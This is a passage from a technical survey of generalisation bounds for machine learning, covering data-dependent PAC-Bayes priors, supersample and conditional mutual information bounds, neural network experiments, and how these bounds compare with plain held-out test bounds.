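The prior must not depend on the k remaining points, but the model may be trained on all N. This is valid because the bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, including one fitted to those k points, though Ambroladze and colleagues concede that it might at first look like "cheating". When the model is trained on all N points, T_k is a training loss, and the KL term accounts for what the model learned from the k points.

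The memoriser shows the difference. Give it the same 2,000 coin-flip points, and let the prior use 1,000 of them. The prior knows those 1,000 labels and assigns a random label to every other possible input. The posterior is the same distribution, restricted to models that also agree with the remaining 1,000 labels. Under the prior, the chance of such agreement is 1 in 2^1000, so the KL divergence is 1,000 log 2 = 693 nats. T_k is zero, and kl(0‖R) = −log(1 − R), so at δ = 0.05 the bound becomes

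R ≤ 1 − exp(−(693 + 7.1)/1000) ≈ 0.504.

The model's true risk is 0.5. This bound accounts almost exactly for the memorisation that the supersample bound could not detect.

| | Supersample bound | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| What the prior sees | all 2n points, but not the selector | m of the N points |
| What the model sees | the n training points | all N points |
| Loss used to compute the bound | training loss on n points | loss on the N − m points that the prior did not see |
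| What the bound limits | held-out loss (true risk only after conversion) | true risk |
| Training against the bound | leaks held-out points through the prior | allowed |

The second method also allows rules that would leak information in a supersample. Dziugaite and colleagues stopped training when the error on all N points, including those in T_k, fell below a target. In other experiments they minimised the bound directly. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centred on the random starting weights gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. A prior trained on 70% of the data reduced these to 2.2% and 3.1%.

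Using half the data to choose the prior makes the bound's denominator smaller. Grünwald and colleagues note that this loses a factor of 2 in the bound, but that the better prior often more than makes up for it. In a supersample, the prior can depend on every point and the denominator stays at about n, but the model is trained on only half of the labelled data.

Ambroladze and colleagues tested their method on support vector machines. On Ringnorm, an artificial two-class problem, the standard bound averaged 21.2%, while the test error was 2.6%. Using half the training data to learn a single prior worsened the bound to 26.5%. The prior pointed in a useful direction, but its distance from the origin was wrong. Allowing a choice of ten distances lowered the bound to 10.9%, even though the union bound over them added log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the complexity term. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent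 Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) also describes an "expectation prior" that needs no separate data.

Dziugaite and colleagues show that a prior trained on data can be essential. In their example, a linear classifier learns from 100 points in one pass, with a step size of 1/t at point t. The first few points therefore add the most noise to the final weights, and no prior can predict that noise unless it depends on those points. Even the best data-independent prior, which requires full knowledge of the data distribution, gives a vacuous bound. A prior trained on the first 24 points gives an average bound of about 15%, computed on the other 76.

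### Data that arrive in sequence

Both methods assume independent points. That assumption fails when a learner's behaviour affects the data it receives next, as when a recommendation system learns from clicks on its own recommendations. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* explains the problem this causes in a supersample and proposes a replacement.

In the paper's simplest example, the learner remembers one bit. Each round generates two candidate labels by copying this bit and flipping each copy with probability η. A fair coin selects one candidate, which becomes the learner's new bit. Suppose η = 10% and the candidates in some round are 0 and 1. Each candidate in the next round is then a 1 with probability 10% if the coin selects the 0, or 90% if it selects the 1.

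This breaks the usual proof, which flips an earlier coin while holding the whole table fixed. Later rows also contain information about earlier coins. If both candidates in the next round are 0, the odds are 81 to 1 that the earlier coin selected the 0. So a prior that depends on the full table can contain information about the selector, which violates the first condition.

The replacement compares the two candidates one round at a time. The proof fixes what the learner has seen so far and the current pair, and flips only the current coin. It needs two assumptions. The learner's update may use the current pair only through the selected candidate, and swapping the two candidates must leave their joint distribution unchanged, given the learner's history. The average held-out gap over n rounds is then at most

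(2/n) Σ √(2Iₜ),

where Iₜ is the information that the updated model's loss on the first candidate reveals about the coin in round t, given the history and the current pair.

For the one-bit learner with η = 10%, the true gap is 18 percentage points and the bound is 99.9, barely below the trivial value. The bound is tighter in a simulation of a randomised threshold classifier whose past updates affect its future inputs. After 200 rounds, the average gap was 1.2 points and the bound was 4.7.

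If the two candidates here are independent given the history, the average held-out loss equals the average risk of the successive models, each measured just after its update and on the distribution of its own round. It is not the risk of the final model on one fixed distribution. If the candidates are only exchangeable, held-out loss need not measure risk at all. For example, two copies of one point are exchangeable, so the bound on the held-out gap covers them, but a model that has memorized the first copy can have low loss on the second whatever its true risk.

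The paper does bound the final model's average true risk for one kind of adaptive learning, called *streaming active learning*. Inputs arrive one by one from a fixed distribution, and the learner requests each label with some probability p. The analysis weights the loss on each requested label by 1/p to compensate for the labels the learner skips. The bound is proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is the lowest probability the learner may use. For the same amount of information, allowing probabilities as low as 10% therefore makes the bound ten times larger than requesting every label would.

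All these sequential results hold on average and require bounded losses. The paper leaves high-probability guarantees as an open problem, so it has no counterpart to the single-draw bound for a single run of an adaptive learner.

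## What have supersample bounds shown for neural networks?

Researchers have computed supersample bounds for image classifiers ranging from LeNet-5 to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 25 million weights. Experiments in 2020 measured how much a network's weights reveal about the selector, and bounded held-out loss with 95% confidence. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 used the network's predictions or losses instead of its weights. These later experiments bounded average true risk, and their bounds are much closer to the measured error than the 2020 bounds, but they depend on estimates from a limited number of training runs.

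### Noise around the trained weights

Hellström and Durisi tested two networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. One was a version of LeNet-5 with 431,080 weights, and the other was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units each and 837,610 weights. Using all 60,000 training images as the supersample gives n = 30,000.

To keep the KL divergence finite, Hellström and Durisi added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bounded the error of the noisy network. They chose the largest σ that kept the average training error of five noisy copies within a set threshold of the original network's, usually 5 percentage points for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST. The prior was centred on the average weights of ten networks, as described earlier, and the search for its standard deviation always ended at the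 posterior's value, σ. In that case

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/(2σ²),

where μ₁ is the vector of trained weights and μ₂ the centre of the prior. Doubling the noise cuts the divergence to a quarter if the centres stay put. All the networks started from the same random weights, which probably helped to keep μ₁ close to μ₂.

The best bounds were similar to those that Dziugaite and colleagues had obtained with priors trained on part of the data:

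| Network and data | Hellström and Durisi: held-out loss | Dziugaite and colleagues: true risk |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 600–600 network, MNIST | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The figures in the middle column bound the average held-out loss of the noisy networks with 95% confidence, and converting them into bounds on true risk adds about a percentage point. The single-draw bounds were numerically indistinguishable from these PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite and colleagues also got much lower figures by training networks directly against their bound, but that isn't possible with a supersample prior.

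When Hellström and Durisi raised the threshold to 15 points for MNIST and 45 for Fashion-MNIST, the bounds improved but the noisy networks made more errors. A low bound of this kind is a guarantee about the noisy network, which can be much less accurate than the original trained network.

### Long training, small samples and random labels

The bounds first tightened during training, then loosened as the original networks' training error fell to around 0.1%. One plausible reason is that networks trained on different halves keep moving apart, which increases ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

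The bounds were also vacuous for small training sets, even though the networks generalised almost perfectly. As the training set size n grew, the slow-rate and fast-rate bounds fell in much the same way. Hellström and Durisi conclude from this that the KL divergence was growing almost in proportion to n.

The worst results came from a test that grouped the digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Both bounds below are on held-out loss, with 95% confidence.

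| Labels replaced | Training loss | Held-out loss | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.106 | 0.216 | 5.56 | 44.5 |
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.364 | 9.81 | 141 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 0.461 | 10.5 | 160 |
| 100% | 0.081 | 0.494 | 11.7 | 200 |

The bounds rise with the held-out loss, but all of them are vacuous, and the slow-rate bound is about 25 times too large throughout.

The table also shows that most of that excess comes from using an average of ten networks in place of the exact prior, which averages the posterior over all selectors. Solving either formula for the KL divergence gives about 15 nats per training point at 25% random labels and 67 at 100%. With the exact prior, the divergence can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per point, because that prior includes the posterior for each selector with weight 2⁻ⁿ. The slow-rate bound at 25% random labels would then have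 been below about 1.3 instead of 5.56, though it might still have been vacuous.

### From weights to predictions

Measuring information in the weights is also a problem when training is deterministic. Each selector then usually leads to slightly different weights, so someone who knows the supersample could in principle identify the whole selector from the weights. This makes the CMI n log 2, so the basic bound on the average gap is √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18 however well the network generalises.

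Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, replaced the weights with the network's predictions on the supersample. They call the resulting measure *functional CMI*, or f-CMI. Fix a supersample and let Fᵢ be the network's predictions on the two points in row i. Then I(Fᵢ; Sᵢ) is the information that these two predictions reveal about coin i when the selector and any randomness in training vary. For losses between 0 and 1,

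|E[R − T]| ≤ (1/n) Σ E[√(2 I(Fᵢ; Sᵢ))],

where the expectation on the right is over supersamples. The left-hand side already involves average true risk, so no conversion is needed.

The observer has to see both predictions in each row of the table. An observer who saw only the held-out predictions would learn nothing about the coins from a memoriser that gives the same answer to every new image, even though its generalisation gap is large. If the observer saw only the training predictions, it could often work out which points they belong to by comparing them with the labels, even if the algorithm hadn't overfitted.

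Harutyunyan and colleagues also considered groups of rows, and proved that the bound is tightest when rows are measured one at a time. This version is also the easiest to estimate, because with two classes Fᵢ has only four possible values.

Measuring the information in predictions instead of weights also avoids the problem of contrived algorithms that encode their training data in the later digits of a threshold. For any algorithm that picks a classifier from a class of VC dimension d, with 2n > d + 1, all 2n predictions together contain at most d log(2en/d) nats of information, where e ≈ 2.718. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 10.9 nats, compared with up to 6,931 for the weights, so the average gap is at most 4.7 percentage points.

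Another version of the bound uses the *stability* of algorithms that output continuous scores. Suppose that replacing one training point changes the score on that point by β in root mean square, and that the loss changes by at most γ per unit of score. With k scores, the average gap is then at most 2.83 k^(1/4) √(γβ). For one score, γ = 1 and β = 0.001, this is 8.9 points. The proof adds noise to the scores so that they contain little information about the coin, then accounts for how much the noise could have changed the loss. The bound doesn't apply to the 0–1 loss, because that loss jumps when a prediction changes class.

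### The first prediction-based experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 weights to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. They fixed the random seed, which made training deterministic and would have made a bound based on the weights useless. The f-CMI bound was non-vacuous with only 75 training images. Making the layers four times wider, which raised the total to about 3 million weights, hardly changed the results. With 4,000 training images, the wider network's gap was about 1 percentage point.

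They then took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. With n = 20,000 training images, the average gap was 5 points and the bound was 16. The bound was also about three times the gap at the other training-set sizes.

Weight-based bounds are infinite or trivial for the usual training method, so Harutyunyan and colleagues made the comparison using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise at every step. The weight-based bound they used was an earlier one designed for SGLD, and it depends on how gradients vary during training. After one pass through 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap was about 2 points, the f-CMI bound about 10, and the earlier bound about 45. These figures also concern average true risk.

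In training on the digits 4 and 9, the older bound did better than the f-CMI bound up to the 12th pass through the data. The f-CMI bound started high even though the generalization gap was tiny, and it followed the gap closely only after about 16 passes, once test accuracy had levelled off.

### From predictions to losses and loss differences

The held-out gap depends only on the coins and the loss differences Δᵢ, so a bound on it needs even less information than the predictions contain.

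Steinke and Zakynthinou had already defined *evaluated CMI*, which measures the information in the losses, in their 2020 paper. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, proved a version for one row at a time, with the pair of losses Lᵢ in place of the predictions Fᵢ. Wang and Mao went on to replace the pair with its difference Δᵢ, which gives *loss-difference CMI*. For each supersample the four measures are in the order

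I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ I(Lᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ I(Fᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ I(W; Sᵢ),

where W stands for the weights.

The reason is the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that calculations on a quantity can't add information about something else. The weights and the supersample determine the predictions, the predictions and the labels determine the losses, and the two losses determine their difference. None of these steps uses the coin, so later quantities contain no more information about it than earlier ones.

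Each step, from predictions to losses and from losses to their difference, can discard a lot of information about the coin. Suppose a network always misclassifies a particular 3, as a 5 when the image was in training and as an 8 when it was held out. The predictions determine the coin, but the loss is 1 either way. This can't happen with two classes, because the label and the loss determine the prediction, so f-CMI and evaluated CMI are equal. Or suppose a network classifies both images in a row correctly when the coin is 0 and both incorrectly when it is 1. The pair of losses determines the coin, but their difference is always zero, so the row contributes nothing to the gap.

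Wang and Mao also prove a bound that does not condition on the supersample at all:

|E[R − T]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2 I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ)).

Here the observer sees only the loss difference, not the two images, and I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ) is measured over random supersamples as well as random coins. Because the coins are independent of the supersample, this information is at most the conditional information averaged over supersamples. The resulting bound can still be larger than the f-CMI bound, which takes the square root for each supersample before averaging. In some of Wang and Mao's experiments, the f-CMI bound was tighter than the unconditional loss-difference bound.

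### Getting rid of the square root

When training loss is small, changing the formula can matter more than changing the measure of information. Hellström and Durisi's main improvement uses the divergence between two coins, kl, in place of a simple difference. Writing T̄ and R̄ for average training loss and average true risk, they prove that

kl(T̄ ‖ (T̄ + R̄)/2) ≤ (1/n) Σ I(Lᵢ; Sᵢ | Z̃).

The midpoint appears because a model chosen without reference to the coins has an expected loss on either half that is midway between the average training loss and the average true risk. The bound on average true risk is the largest R̄ that satisfies the inequality. If training loss is always zero and the right-hand side is B, this bound is 2 − 2e⁻ᴮ. Another bound, which requires zero training loss, gives a lower value, B/log 2.

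Wang and Mao found an exact formula for 0–1 loss and zero training loss:

R̄ = (1/(n log 2)) Σ I(Δᵢ; Sᵢ).

As in the earlier bound for zero training loss, each held-out error reveals how a coin landed. When the difference is zero, an observer who doesn't know the images learns nothing about the coin, because the two columns are interchangeable. So the information is log 2 times the probability of a held-out error. Wang and Mao compare this to a communication channel that either delivers a bit intact or loses it.

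The loss difference is less useful when training loss isn't zero, because fast-rate bounds compare held-out loss with a multiple of training loss, and the difference doesn't determine that comparison. Wang and Mao's solution is to use a single loss, ℓᵢ, on the column 0 point, whether or not it was in training. They prove that

R̄ ≤ (1 + C₁)T̄ + (1/(C₂n)) Σ I(ℓᵢ; Sᵢ)

for suitable positive constants C₁ and C₂. Two refinements replace the extra C₁T̄ with C₁ times either the variance of the training losses or a measure of "sharpness", which reflects how much the loss on a training point varies from run to run. For fixed constants and 0–1 loss, the saving grows with the square of the training loss, so it is negligible at 1% and substantial at 30%.

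A small example shows how much these formulas can differ. Suppose a network gets every training image right. One row in ten contains a hard image, which the network gets wrong whenever it is held out. That happens half the time, and the network gets everything else right, so its average true risk is 5%. Given the supersample, the network's result on a hard image reveals that row's coin, while its results on the other rows reveal nothing about theirs.

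| Method | Bound on average true risk |
|---|---|
| Square root for each supersample, then average | 11.8% |
| Average information over supersamples, then square root | 37.2% |
| Unconditional loss difference, square root | 26.3% |
| kl bound with evaluated CMI | 13.4% |
| Zero-training-loss bound with evaluated CMI | 10.0% |
| Single-loss bound for zero training loss | 5.1% |
| Exact formula with unconditional loss difference | 5.0% |

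Taking the square root before averaging helps because only a few rows are informative. The last two methods do best because the observer no longer knows which rows contain hard images. An observer who knows this can infer the result of the coin flip from the absence of an error, and the conditional measures also count that information.

### Results from 2022 and 2023

Hellström and Durisi repeated the experiments on the digits 4 and 9 with 75, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 training images. Their kl bound on average true risk was much tighter than the square-root bound. For the three smaller sizes, every network had zero training error, so the zero-training-loss bound applied, and it was the tightest. With 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so that bound was not valid. The kl bound also clearly improved on the square-root bound for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

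They also replaced half or all of the labels for 4 and 9 with random ones. The bounds on average true risk gave what they call "somewhat reasonable estimates" of the test error, whereas the weight-based bounds were 5 or more. This is partly because the new formulas limit how large the bound can get. With zero training loss, for example, the evaluated-CMI bound can't exceed 1, because each coin holds only log 2 nats. But when all the labels are random the test error is 50%, so a bound must be well below 1 to be a reasonable estimate.

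Hellström and Durisi then varied the learning rate, width and depth of the small network. The bounds identified the settings with the lowest and highest test error. This was clearest with 75 training images, where the settings made a large difference. Hellström and Durisi suggest that such bounds might eventually guide network design.

Wang and Mao first tested a linear classifier on artificial data with five features. When a straight boundary could separate the two classes, the variance bound almost equaled the measured gap. At zero training loss this bound reduces to the single-loss bound, which was similarly close in the example above, giving 5.1% for a true risk of 5%. When the classes overlapped, the square-root bounds were tighter than the kl bound. With ten overlapping classes, the kl bound was vacuous at every sample size, and only the unconditional loss-difference bound was non-vacuous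 at all of them.

Wang and Mao then used the same networks and image data as the earlier papers. The sharpness and variance bounds were significantly tighter than the kl bound, both for the digits 4 and 9 and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. With SGLD and 4,000 training images, the older gradient-based bound was still tighter before the fifth pass through the data, but the sharpness bound narrowed the gap. All of Wang and Mao's bounds apply to average true risk.

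### Estimating the information by retraining

The experiments estimate the information from a limited number of selectors, as follows.

1. For one supersample, train a network under each of several selectors and record its losses on all 2n images.
2. For each row, count how often each outcome occurred with each value of the coin. Treat these frequencies as probabilities and calculate the mutual information.
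3. Repeat with other supersamples and average the results.

Step 2 is called a *plug-in* estimate. In these experiments the numbers of runs for each training-set size were as follows.

| Experiment | Supersamples | Selectors for each | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 4 and 9 (Hellström and Durisi; Wang and Mao) | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (Hellström and Durisi; Wang and Mao) | 2 | 40 | 80 |
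| Artificial data, linear classifier (Wang and Mao) | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

With 30 runs per row, the estimate can easily be too high. Suppose the coin for a row comes up heads in 15 of the 30 runs, and the network makes exactly one error on that row, for reasons unrelated to the coin. Because the single error coincides with either heads or tails, the plug-in estimate is 0.024 nats, although the true value is zero. After the square root, that row contributes 22 percentage points. Hellström and Durisi suggest overestimation as one possible reason why the bound is so high early in training. One would expect many such stray errors at that stage.

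The estimate can also be too low. For example, if one image in a row is misclassified 1% of the time when it is held out and never otherwise, the row's correct contribution to the square-root bound is 8.3 points. But in most sets of 30 runs the error never happens, so the estimated contribution is zero. The average estimate is about 3 points.

Averaging over thousands of rows smooths out some of this noise, but the rows share the same few supersamples and training runs, while the theorem requires an average over all possible supersamples. For a quantity between 0 and 1 estimated from five independent supersamples, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 55 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is probably far smaller, but the plotted curves show standard deviations, not limits that hold with a stated probability. On CIFAR-10, the supersamples also aren't independent.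 With n = 20,000, each contains 40,000 of the dataset's 60,000 images, so any two share at least 20,000.

The curve in a graph is therefore an estimate of the proved bound, which uses the exact information. Wang and Mao's unconditional measures should be easier to estimate. If an algorithm treats all training points alike, the information is the same for every row, so thousands of rows can be pooled.

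The 2020 experiments avoid most of this difficulty because the KL divergence between two normal distributions has an exact formula. The PAC-Bayes bound still requires the training loss averaged over all possible noise, which Hellström and Durisi estimated from five noisy networks. The single-draw bound doesn't need that average. It uses the training loss and information density of one noisy network, and both can be computed exactly.

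Hellström and Durisi also prove a high-probability bound based on losses. It has the same form as their slow-rate bound on held-out loss, but its KL divergence compares distributions over the whole table of 2n losses. Comparing them row by row would make the bound much looser, and a few runs can't estimate the full divergence, which can be as large as 2,773 nats when n = 4,000. If 30 runs give 30 different tables, the plug-in estimate is log 30, or 3.4 nats, and using it in the formula would appear to limit the held-out gap to 7.3 points at 95% confidence. The same calculation would give 7.3 points for a network that had memorised random labels and had a held-out gap of 50 points.

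### Experiments from 2026

The 2026 tests described earlier compared the bounds with the average held-out gap. They used logistic regression and a randomised threshold classifier, both much smaller than ResNet-50.

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, from October 2026, adds normal noise to the n loss differences and studies how much information about the coins remains. It compares an observer who sees each noisy difference separately, one who sees them all together, and one who also knows the supersample. Each learns at least as much about the coins as the one before, and the last learns no more than someone who knows the exact model and the supersample.

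The measurements are for two linear methods, ridge regression and its logistic counterpart, with 64 times as many dimensions as training points. A theorem in the paper uses a few summary statistics of the loss differences, such as their average size, to calculate lower and upper limits on the information. Wherever the estimated information was at least 0.01 bits per pair, the lower limit was at least 0.63 times the estimate and the upper limit was at most 1.51 times the estimate. If similar limits were tight for deep networks, they could be used to check estimates from few runs, but these measurements don't test that.

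## If held-out data are available, what does the bound add to a plain test?

Anyone who computes a supersample bound for a real neural network has n labelled points that the network never trained on. Counting the network's errors on those points gives a guarantee on true risk that is simpler than the supersample bound and usually much tighter. The bound therefore needs another justification, which might be that it works where there are no held-out data or that it helps to explain why the network generalises.

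### Counting errors on the held-out half

Take the MNIST experiments, where n = 30,000, and let δ = 0.05. Only an upper limit on true risk matters here, so a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With 95% confidence,

R ≤ H + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) = H + √(log 20/60,000) ≈ H + 0.0071.

The bound from a plain test holds for any network and any training method, as long as the held-out points had no influence on the network. If LeNet-5 with added weight noise misclassifies 5% of the held-out images, its true risk is at most 5.7%. The best supersample bound from Hellström and Durisi for such a network is about 16% after conversion to true risk. With a quarter of the labels randomised, the held-out loss was 21.6%, so a test on 30,000 points would limit true risk to 22.3%, while the tighter of the two supersample bounds was 5.56, or 556%.

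The supersample route finds an upper limit on H, then adds Hoeffding's margin for the difference between H and R. The plain test adds the same margin to H itself. So even with better constants, the supersample route's limit on R is at least as high as the test's whenever its limit on H is correct. The supersample route also has an extra chance of failing, because its limit on H may be wrong.

The average bounds based on predictions or losses are in a similar position. The runs used to estimate the information already provide held-out losses, and averaging those losses gives an unbiased estimate of average true risk without any information theory.

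Hoeffding's inequality isn't even the best test. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, set out two sharper ones, which they take from John Langford. For the 0–1 loss, the number of errors that a fixed model makes on m fresh points has a binomial distribution. After k errors, the upper limit on true risk is the largest p for which

P(a Binomial(m, p) variable is at most k) ≥ δ.

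The limit is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have probability at least δ. The Chernoff bound is slightly looser but also covers other losses between 0 and 1. Its limit is the largest R for which kl(H‖R) ≤ log(1/δ)/m.

| Upper limit on true risk, 95% confidence, 30,000 points | 1% held-out error | 5% held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.71% | 5.71% |
| Chernoff | 1.15% | 5.31% |
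| Exact binomial | 1.10% | 5.21% |

The exact test also works for a network with random weight noise. If the tester draws new weights for every held-out image, errors on different images are independent, and each occurs with probability R, the posterior's average true risk. If the tester draws the weights once and reuses them for every image, the limit applies only to the network with those weights.

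### What the comparisons found

Several papers have compared held-out tests with PAC-Bayes bounds, most of them using priors trained on part of the data. These bounds are stronger competitors to a test than supersample bounds are, because they limit true risk directly, without converting a guarantee on the held-out half.

In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks with plain test bounds. In each case they took the network at the centre of the prior, skipped the second stage of training, and used the remaining points as a test set. The test gave a smaller upper bound on the error in 13 of the 14 cases. For a convolutional network on MNIST, with 30,000 points left for testing, the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55% and the test bound 1.20%, both at 96.5% confidence. For a 15-layer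 network on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 19.5% and 17.4%. The exception was the Electricity dataset, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the test bound 22.9%. They used the Chernoff version of the test bound; the exact version would have been slightly lower.

The two methods certify different models, since the PAC-Bayes network also learned from the second part of the data. It can't have learned much from that part, though, because a tight bound needs a prior with a small variance, which keeps the posterior close to the prior. Hellström and colleagues cite similar findings by Lotfi and colleagues, who also got equal or better bounds by testing the prior without training it further.

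A plain test has less of an advantage over the bound when data are scarce. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) includes an experiment in which true risk stayed near 22% while the average PAC-Bayes limit, computed on the training data, fell from 60% at n = 50 to 26.4% at n = 5,000. With two classes, a limit of 60% doesn't show that the classifier beats a coin toss. A Hoeffding test on 50 held-out points would give a limit of about 40% for a classifier with 22% error, but those points would have to be collected separately or taken from the training data.

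Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with test-set bounds on artificial classification tasks with as few as 30 points. To see how tight each method could be in principle, they trained the learning algorithm, the prior and in some cases the form of the bound on thousands of similar tasks. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test, but the exact binomial test, with 12 points for training and 18 for testing, was tighter still. The form of the test matters a lot at this size. At the 90% confidence they used, one error in 18 gives an upper limit on the true error rate of 19.9% with the exact test and 24.4% with Chernoff. They also prove that when the posterior equals the prior, the standard PAC-Bayes argument can at best give the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact test.

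However, at that split, the learner with the tightest guarantee had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes learner, which had trained on all 30 points.

### When nobody can spare a test set

That result is the practical argument for bounds that need no held-out data. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) proposes networks that come with a certificate computed from the training data, so that no labels have to go to a test set. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which is about language models that grade text, notes that datasets for safety work are often small, so it is hard to spare any for testing. It also points out that a test limit depends only on the error rate and the number of test points, so two models with the same test results get the same limit even if one is far simpler.

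Supersample theory can provide such guarantees when a counting argument limits the information term for every possible ghost sample, as in the work of Grünwald and colleagues. Suppose an algorithm trains on all 60,000 MNIST images, always fits them perfectly, and builds its model from just 100 of them. The information term is then at most 100 log(120,000) ≈ 1,170 nats. Averaging the zero-training-loss bound over ghost samples gives

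R ≤ (1,170 + log 20)/(60,000 log 2) ≈ 2.8%

with 95% confidence. This covers the model trained on every available label. A test on 10,000 held-out images might well give a lower figure, but for a model trained on only 50,000.

Nobody has obtained the supersample figures for deep networks in this way. The weight-based bounds used a prior trained on both halves, and the prediction-based ones used the networks' results on both halves. A formula such as d log(2n) doesn't help with networks that have hundreds of thousands of weights, because their VC dimension is too large relative to n.

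### Certifying and explaining

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives three reasons for wanting a generalisation bound: to explain why a network generalises, to predict how well it will perform, and to find ideas for better training algorithms. A test on held-out data is a good way to predict performance on other new data, but it doesn't explain how training on one set of images produced a network that works on images it had never seen.

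Nagarajan proposes that an explanation of why a learner succeeded should use no more information than the learner had, though he questions this standard later in the thesis. The bounds for VC classes and compression schemes meet the standard, but the bounds computed for neural networks do not, because they use the held-out half.

A numerically loose bound can still be informative if it rises and falls with the true gap. Nagarajan considers the dependence on n especially important, and also mentions label noise and network width. The experiments look encouraging by this measure. The bounds generally fell as n grew and rose as more labels were randomised, and the prediction-based bound hardly changed when the network became wider.

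But held-out loss does all of this too, and the information term may be little more than held-out loss in different units. When training loss is always zero, Wang and Mao's exact formula makes the total information in the loss differences equal to log 2 times the expected number of held-out errors. With 30,000 pairs and an average true risk of 1%, that is 300 errors, or 208 nats. This information therefore correlates perfectly with true risk for every architecture and dataset, whatever the reason the network generalises. A graph showing that the two move together can check the estimation, but it can't be evidence for an explanation of why the network generalises.

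Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a related problem with priors. For most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best possible limit on true risk depends only on the distribution of training error among models drawn from the prior, so the networks' structure matters only through that distribution. If a prior produced the same spread of training errors on real labels as on random ones, the best limit would be the same for both. A good limit therefore requires a prior that already gives more weight to good classifiers.

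Picard-Weibel and colleagues work out how strongly the prior must already favour accurate models for one standard PAC-Bayes bound. To certify an error rate of 1.5% on 60,000 points, the prior must give a probability of at least about 5 × 10^−12 to models with under 1.65% training error. A model that guessed every MNIST digit at random would do this well with probability below 10^−50,000. Even a prior that sorted the images perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, and then labelled the groups at random would give such models a probability of only about 2 × 10^−20. Training the prior on data solves the problem, but the interesting question is then why that training generalised. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". The same seems true of a supersample prior centred on the average of ten trained networks.

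*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) is more favourable. It treats non-vacuous bounds for deep networks and language models as support for the broader thesis that large models generalise because training favours simple, compressible solutions among the many that fit the data. This is at least the right kind of claim, because measuring how far a network compresses requires no held-out labels. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds using a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but credit it to compression, which they think PAC-Bayes only quantifies.

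Evidence that the information term explains the gap would have to go beyond correlation. Researchers would need to derive the term from the algorithm and the training data, then use it to predict the gap in untested settings. They would also need to intervene, for example by changing how much training reveals about the selector while holding training loss and network size fixed, and check whether the gap changes as predicted.

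For simple algorithms, a proof can bound the information in advance. The supersample experiments on deep networks don't do this, because the researchers estimated the information after training, using both halves. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of information on generalization, because varying the learning rate, width or depth changes many things at once. Hellström and Durisi came closest by adding more noise to the weights, which reveals less about the selector but does not hold training loss fixed. Hellström and colleagues write that the utility and interpretation of numerical bounds for neural networks is "not entirely clear".

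### Which model has the guarantee?

A supersample bound applies to a model trained on n of the 2n labelled points. After the evaluation, someone who wants to use a network would normally train it on all 2n, and neither the bound nor the plain test covers that network. Both can certify the network trained on n points, but an owner who deploys it gives up any improvement from training on the other n.

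The 2020 bounds also cover only noisy networks, whereas people typically use the network without the noise, as Hellström and colleagues point out. A single-draw bound helps only a little, since the one network it covers is still a noisy copy. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) gives single-draw bounds for ordinary PAC-Bayes priors. Averaged over 400 sampled networks, they were tighter than the bounds for the randomised network, and they remove the need to sample many networks to get a low risk. The prediction-based supersample bounds cover noiseless networks, but only on average over training runs, whereas a plain test covers the particular noiseless network being used.

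*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) builds a certificate for the network that someone actually deploys, using held-out error, stability, and agreement between models trained on different parts of the data. It also mentions work by Than and Phan, who obtained non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks by dividing up the data in advance. Agreement helps because, under the 0–1 loss, two classifiers' true error rates differ by at most the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. If a test shows that the half-data network has a true risk of at most 1.1%, and the retrained network disagrees with it on at most 0.5% of inputs, then the retrained network's true risk is at most 1.6%. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels.

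### More data can make a model worse

In practice, a network trained on 2n points is usually at least as good as one trained on n, but no theorem guarantees this for every learner. Ordinary linear regression is a well-known exception, and it is simple enough for its expected error to have an exact formula.

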